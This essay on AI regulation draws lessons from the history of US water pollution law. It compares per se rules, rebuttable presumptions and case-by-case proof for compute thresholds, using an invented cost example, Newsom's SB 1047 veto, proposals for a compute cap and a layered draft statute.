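American lawmakers have tried both approaches to water pollution. Under a 1948 statute, the federal government could sue a polluter only if it could prove that the pollution endangered people in another state. Officials never used the procedure before Congress revised it in 1956. The revised procedure began with a conference of federal and state officials, followed by a public hearing and, as a last resort, a lawsuit. In 1965 Congress also told the states to set quality standards for interstate waters. The government could sue a polluter whose discharge lowered water quality below the standard, but had to give 180 days' notice.

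GAO's *Water Pollution Abatement Program*, published in March 1972, reported that by February 1971 officials had held 51 conferences, involving more than 1,300 towns and 1,700 industrial plants. They had gone on to hold four hearings, none since 1961, and had brought one lawsuit. Even if a discharge endangered people's health, at least 32 weeks had to pass between the notice of a conference and a hearing, and the polluter then had at least 26 more weeks to clean up. None of the 17 polluters given a timetable at one 1963 conference kept to it. Eight years later, seven had finished the work, two had closed and three had not even submitted preliminary plans.

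One obstacle was that EPA, which took over the programme in 1970, had to prove that a river had got worse or that people were in danger, and then connect this to a particular town or factory. This was difficult on a river with many factories, because each could blame the others.

The much older Refuse Act of 1899 allowed a rough comparison. It banned industrial plants from discharging waste into navigable waters without a permit. Officials had long read it as a law to keep shipping lanes clear, but from March 1970 they used it against pollution. They had to prove that a plant had discharged waste without a permit, not that the waste had affected the water. By October 1971 EPA had referred 73 cases for prosecution, and GAO found enforcement under this act more forceful, timely and effective.

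The legal form was probably not the only cause. Public concern about pollution was rising, and EPA also began to use the older procedure more, increasing the total number of 180-day notices from 14 to 87 during 1971. Some delays had nothing to do with proof. In 1955, one state's water agency asked the attorney general to enforce an order the agency had already issued, and the case ended 11 years later. The Refuse Act's permit system was also slow. By the end of October 1971, the Army Corps of Engineers had received 19,000 applications and issued six permits.

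In October 1972 Congress adopted the per se approach nationwide in what became the Clean Water Act. Nobody may discharge a pollutant from a pipe or ditch without a permit, and the permit limits what comes out. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Environmental Protection Agency v. California State Water Resources Control Board* (1976) that officials no longer had to "work backward from an overpolluted body of water" to find who was responsible. The basic limits depend on what treatment technology can achieve, not on what a particular river can absorb, so a factory on a large, clean river cannot defend itself by showing that its waste did no harm. In return, a discharger that keeps to its permit generally counts as complying with the Act.

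EPA could also set these limits by regulation for whole categories of factories, a power the Supreme Court upheld in a challenge by chemical manufacturers, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours & Co. v. Train* (1977). In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. NRDC* (1985), the Court held by five votes to four that EPA could grant variances even from limits on toxic pollutants. The variance corrects a limit that fits a plant poorly because the plant differs fundamentally from those EPA studied when it set the limit, for instance in its equipment or processes. A plant cannot qualify by showing that the local river is unharmed, a question Congress had closed.

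#### San Francisco's permit

Congress kept water quality standards. If the ordinary limits leave a river too dirty, EPA must add stricter ones to the permits. Sometimes it instead added a general term that forbade the discharger to contribute to a violation of the standards. San Francisco's sewers carry sewage and rainwater together and can overflow in heavy storms. The city challenged such terms in its permit.

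The city won by five votes to four in March 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Supreme Court held that EPA may not use terms that "make the permittee responsible for the quality of the water" it discharges into. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Justice Alito read "limitation" in the Act to mean specific steps that the discharger must follow. He also reasoned that Congress had deliberately dropped the pre-1972 approach, and that the disputed terms would undermine the protection for dischargers that keep to their permits, since a city could follow every specific instruction and still be liable because of the state of the sea. The ruling interprets one statute, so Congress could still authorise such terms.

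Four justices dissented from this part of the ruling. Justice Barrett wrote that taking away the tool could make it harder for EPA to issue the permits that cities and businesses need (The Washington Times, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits* objected that officials may be unable to write specific terms for every situation. If they overlook a hazard, the discharger can go on causing it until officials rewrite the permit. The ruling makes the general terms unenforceable (Morgan Lewis, *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority*, 2025). EPA and several states were removing them from permits by mid-2026 (Beveridge & Diamond, *Water Issues on the Horizon in the Second Half of 2026*, 2026).

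Water law supports the case for regulating AI before anyone is hurt. If an attacker made a pathogen with help from several models, investigators might find it as hard to trace the harm to one developer as EPA found it to trace pollution in a shared river to one discharger. The history gives less support to compute thresholds, because a discharge limit applies to the pollutant itself, while compute is only a rough indicator of capability and a rougher one of danger. A rule based on capability tests would also avoid the need to trace harm back to a developer.

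The Act also has a gap, because fertiliser that rain washes off farmland mostly needs no permit. This runoff is now a leading reason American rivers fail their quality standards. Officials know about the gap because they still measure the rivers, and a regulator of AI would likewise need to look for danger outside its threshold.

### Thirty models

An invented example shows how the five considerations interact. Thirty models cross a compute threshold. Ten are dangerous and twenty are safe, but nobody can tell which without testing. Costs are in millions of dollars.

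- An official assessment of one model costs 3, and so does one application to rebut the presumption.
- Safety duties cost 5 for each safe model. On a dangerous model they are money well spent, so the example does not count them.
- A dangerous model that escapes the duties causes an average loss of 200.
- Under the rebuttable presumption, developers of 10 safe models and 5 dangerous ones apply. All the safe models succeed, and the authority wrongly frees 10 percent of the dangerous ones.
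- Under case-by-case proof, the authority assesses all 30 models and misses 20 percent of the dangerous ones.

| Cost | Per se rule | Rebuttable presumption | Case-by-case proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments or applications | 0 | 15 × 3 = 45 | 30 × 3 = 90 |
| Needless duties | 20 × 5 = 100 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 |
| Missed danger | 0 | 5 × 10% × 200 = 100 | 10 × 20% × 200 = 400 |
| Total | 100 | 195 | 490 |

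The per se rule is wrong about two-thirds of the models, but it costs the least overall because its mistakes cost little. The authority makes only two mistakes on average under case-by-case proof, but they cost 400.

The order changes with the assumptions. In the second row below, the duties cost 20 for each safe model, and in the third row the authority also makes fewer errors.

| Assumptions | Per se rule | Rebuttable presumption | Case-by-case proof |
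|---|---|---|---|
| Duties cost 5; errors of 10% in rebuttals and 20% in assessments | 20 × 5 = **100** | 45 + 50 + 100 = 195 | 90 + 400 = 490 |
| Duties cost 20; same errors | 20 × 20 = 400 | 45 + 200 + 100 = **345** | 90 + 400 = 490 |
| Duties cost 20; errors of 5% in both | 20 × 20 = 400 | 45 + 200 + 50 = 295 | 90 + 100 = **190** |

At a 10 percent error rate in rebuttals, the per se rule is better than the rebuttable presumption if the duties cost less than 14.5 for each safe model. If the duties cost 20, case-by-case proof is better than the rebuttable presumption in the second row only if assessors miss fewer than about 13 percent of dangerous models. Better testing can therefore justify changing the legal form. A drafter could write a presumption now and require the legislature to reconsider it once the authority has measured its error rate.

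The size of the loss matters just as much. If a missed danger costs 2,000 instead of 200, the totals in the third row become 400, 745 and 1,090, and the per se rule is cheapest again.

If the duties in the example cost 20 instead of 5, more developers would probably seek a rebuttal. If all 30 did, the rebuttable presumption would cost 290 in the second row and 190 in the third, the same as case-by-case proof. The two forms would then differ mainly in who has to convince the authority, and so in how often the authority wrongly frees a dangerous model from the duties. The example also assumes that the duties always prevent the harm. If they prevent only half of it, the three totals in the first row rise to 1,100, 1,145 and 1,290, so the choice of form matters less than making the duties work.

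#### Danger below the line

Suppose another 100 models are below the threshold and two of them are dangerous. None of the three forms applies to models below the threshold, so the two dangerous ones would add 2 × 200 = 400 to every total. In the first row, this is four times the amount that needless duties add under the per se rule.

Assessing all 100 models would cost 300 and, at a 20 percent error rate, leave an expected loss of 80. The total of 380 is only 20 less than the expected loss of 400 without assessments. If the authority could instead pick out 20 suspicious models that included both dangerous ones, it would spend 60 and again leave an expected loss of 80, for a total of 140. With these figures, assessing a group of models is worthwhile if more than about one in 53 is dangerous. Public test scores and user reports could help the authority find such a group.

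### Newsom's veto

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best-known attack on a compute threshold when he vetoed the bill SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In its final form, as Pistillo and Villalobos explain, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off models under their control.

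Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and compute instead of their "actual risks". It would have imposed strict standards on large systems that performed only basic functions, whether or not they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and the law could give the public a "false sense of security" about them. He did not want to wait for a catastrophe before regulating, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

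Later developments support the point about small models. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one, and the most easily misused version of the protein model ESM3 probably used very little compute. If the public and officials become less vigilant because a law exists, the unnoticed danger from models below the threshold could even grow.

The argument about use is weaker for the catastrophes that the bill was meant to prevent. Whether a hospital uses a model for critical decisions has little bearing on whether a criminal can get help from it with a weapon. The commentator thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that developers have to build such systems safely because nobody can enforce restrictions on what users do with them afterwards. Newsom also passed over a part of the bill that did depend on risk, which barred developers from releasing a covered model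 if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The bill used compute only to determine who had to check for that risk.

Exactly one year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but imposes lighter duties. One way to reconcile the two decisions is that a crude threshold is easier to accept when unnecessary duties are only a small burden.

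### A fixed limit

Other critics think compute thresholds are too weak. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of compute. Their group includes a member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Most existing compute thresholds trigger further requirements instead of setting a limit. Chip tracking and caps built into the hardware would help enforce the proposed limit.

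They argue that regulators can estimate the risk of flying because aircraft have a long history and engineers know how they fail. Advanced AI has no such history and its failures are not as well understood, so a test for known dangers cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Compute is a poor measure of risk, but it is objective, and a regulator can act on it before the model exists. If a model might escape human control, tests after training may come too late.

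Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms will make any fixed compute limit obsolete. They would lower the limit when broad capability tests show that a model has reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. River measurements serve a similar purpose under the Clean Water Act, since they can show that discharge limits need tightening.

The main objection to a per se ban is that it also stops safe models. By mid-2025 at least 33 known models had probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, and a ban at that level would have prevented all of them. Suppose that banning each safe model in the example causes a loss of 100. A per se ban then causes a loss of 20 × 100 = 2,000. With the original error rates, this is smaller than the loss from a rebuttable ban only if a missed danger causes a loss of more than 1,910, nearly ten times the original figure. Supporters of a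 pause think the potential loss is far larger than that, since it includes human extinction. Their disagreement with Newsom is therefore mostly about how bad the worst outcome would be and how likely it is, which neither compute figures nor past accidents can settle.

### A line that developers can contest

The EU's legislators chose a position between these two. Pistillo and Villalobos defend compute thresholds, which they call a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to sort models, and say their purpose is to pre-select the potentially dangerous ones. If the threshold is imprecise, developers whose models exceed it should be able to contest the classification.

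Unlike either alternative, a rebuttable line lets developers decide which hearings are worth having. A developer with a plainly safe model will apply if its duties are expensive, but may not bother if they are cheap. The authority therefore spends its time on the cases where a mistake would cost the developer most, and it receives evidence it could hardly have gathered alone.

But developers of dangerous models also find the duties expensive, so some of them will apply too. Applicants have to show that their model lacks an ability, and tests are much worse at proving this than at proving that an ability exists. Developers may also apply more than once. If each application for a dangerous model has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 27 percent. A drafter should therefore allow a second application only on new evidence, and let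 the authority run its own tests.

### A layered draft

The three positions concern different consequences of exceeding a regulatory limit, so a single law can treat each consequence differently. This draft uses the EU's figure.

1. **Notification.** A developer must notify the authority within 14 days of learning that a model's training compute has exceeded, or will exceed, 10^25 operations. Evidence that the model is harmless is no excuse for failing to notify.
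2. **Safety duties.** The authority must presume that the model has the dangerous capabilities listed in the schedule, and the developer must carry out the safety duties there. The presumption ends if the developer proves, on the balance of probabilities, that the model lacks those capabilities. The duties apply until the authority decides, and it must decide within 60 working days.
3. **Restriction.** The authority may suspend or withdraw a model only if it proves that the model presents a serious risk. The model's training compute does not prove this by itself, and nor does a breach of clause 1 or 2.
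4. **Models below the line.** The authority may impose the safety duties on another model if it proves that the model has a listed capability.

Clause 1 is conclusive because notification is cheap. At 0.1 per model, notification for all 30 models in the example would cost only 3. Clause 2 suits expensive duties, as in the second row of the table. If the duties cost only 5, a conclusive rule would be better. Clause 3 requires proof because a mistaken ban is the most expensive error, and because a model that the authority wrongly leaves on the market would usually still be subject to the safety duties.

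Problems appear when the draft meets particular cases.

**An ordinary large model.** The Californian company settles its plans for a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March 2027. On 15 March it notifies the authority and submits benchmark forecasts that suggest the model will lack the listed capabilities. Its duties begin on 30 April, when the model crosses the threshold. The authority must decide by about 7 June, so any needless duties last less than six weeks. Training does not finish until late June, so the authority will have seen only forecasts when it decides. It should be able to make its decision conditional on tests of the finished model.

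A second developer trains a model without notifying the authority and refuses to let it examine the model. Clause 3 then rewards the developer's secrecy, because the authority has no evidence of risk and cannot rely on the breach to show it. The draft also needs a power to suspend a model until the developer gives access. This would enforce the duty to cooperate without treating a late form as proof of danger.

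**Published weights.** A third developer notifies the authority on time and plans to publish its model's weights the day after training ends. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and the authority may need months to prove a serious risk. The draft should make the developer wait, say for 30 working days after it hands over its test results. This would delay safe models by six weeks, a real disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months, but the harm from publishing a dangerous model could be permanent.

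**A small biological model.** The smallest version of ESM3 probably used about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so its developer would not have to notify anyone. Clause 4 would let the authority act if it knew about the model, but people could already have downloaded it. A separate notification threshold for biological data would have to be below that figure. It might cover 1,000 harmless models, but at 0.1 each the total loss would be 100, half the loss from one missed danger. Crossing such a low threshold should not automatically trigger the safety duties, because the presumption would be false for most of those models.

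If only 10 of the 30 models above the line have a listed capability, clause 2's presumption is probably false for any one of them. In the United States, an agency that adopted the clause by regulation might therefore lose a court challenge under the test in *Babbitt*. Congress would have a better chance if it enacted the clause, because courts require only a rational connection for presumptions in economic legislation. Congress could also avoid the issue by attaching the duties directly to the compute figure and calling the rebuttal an exemption.

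Someone injured by the model might sue for damages and argue that clause 2 already presumes the model dangerous. But crossing the line is lawful, and the presumption exists to make developers take precautions, not to show that a product is defective. The drafter should therefore add that the presumption applies only for the purposes of this law. An injured person should still be able to rely on a breach of the safety duties if the neglected duty was meant to prevent that kind of injury.
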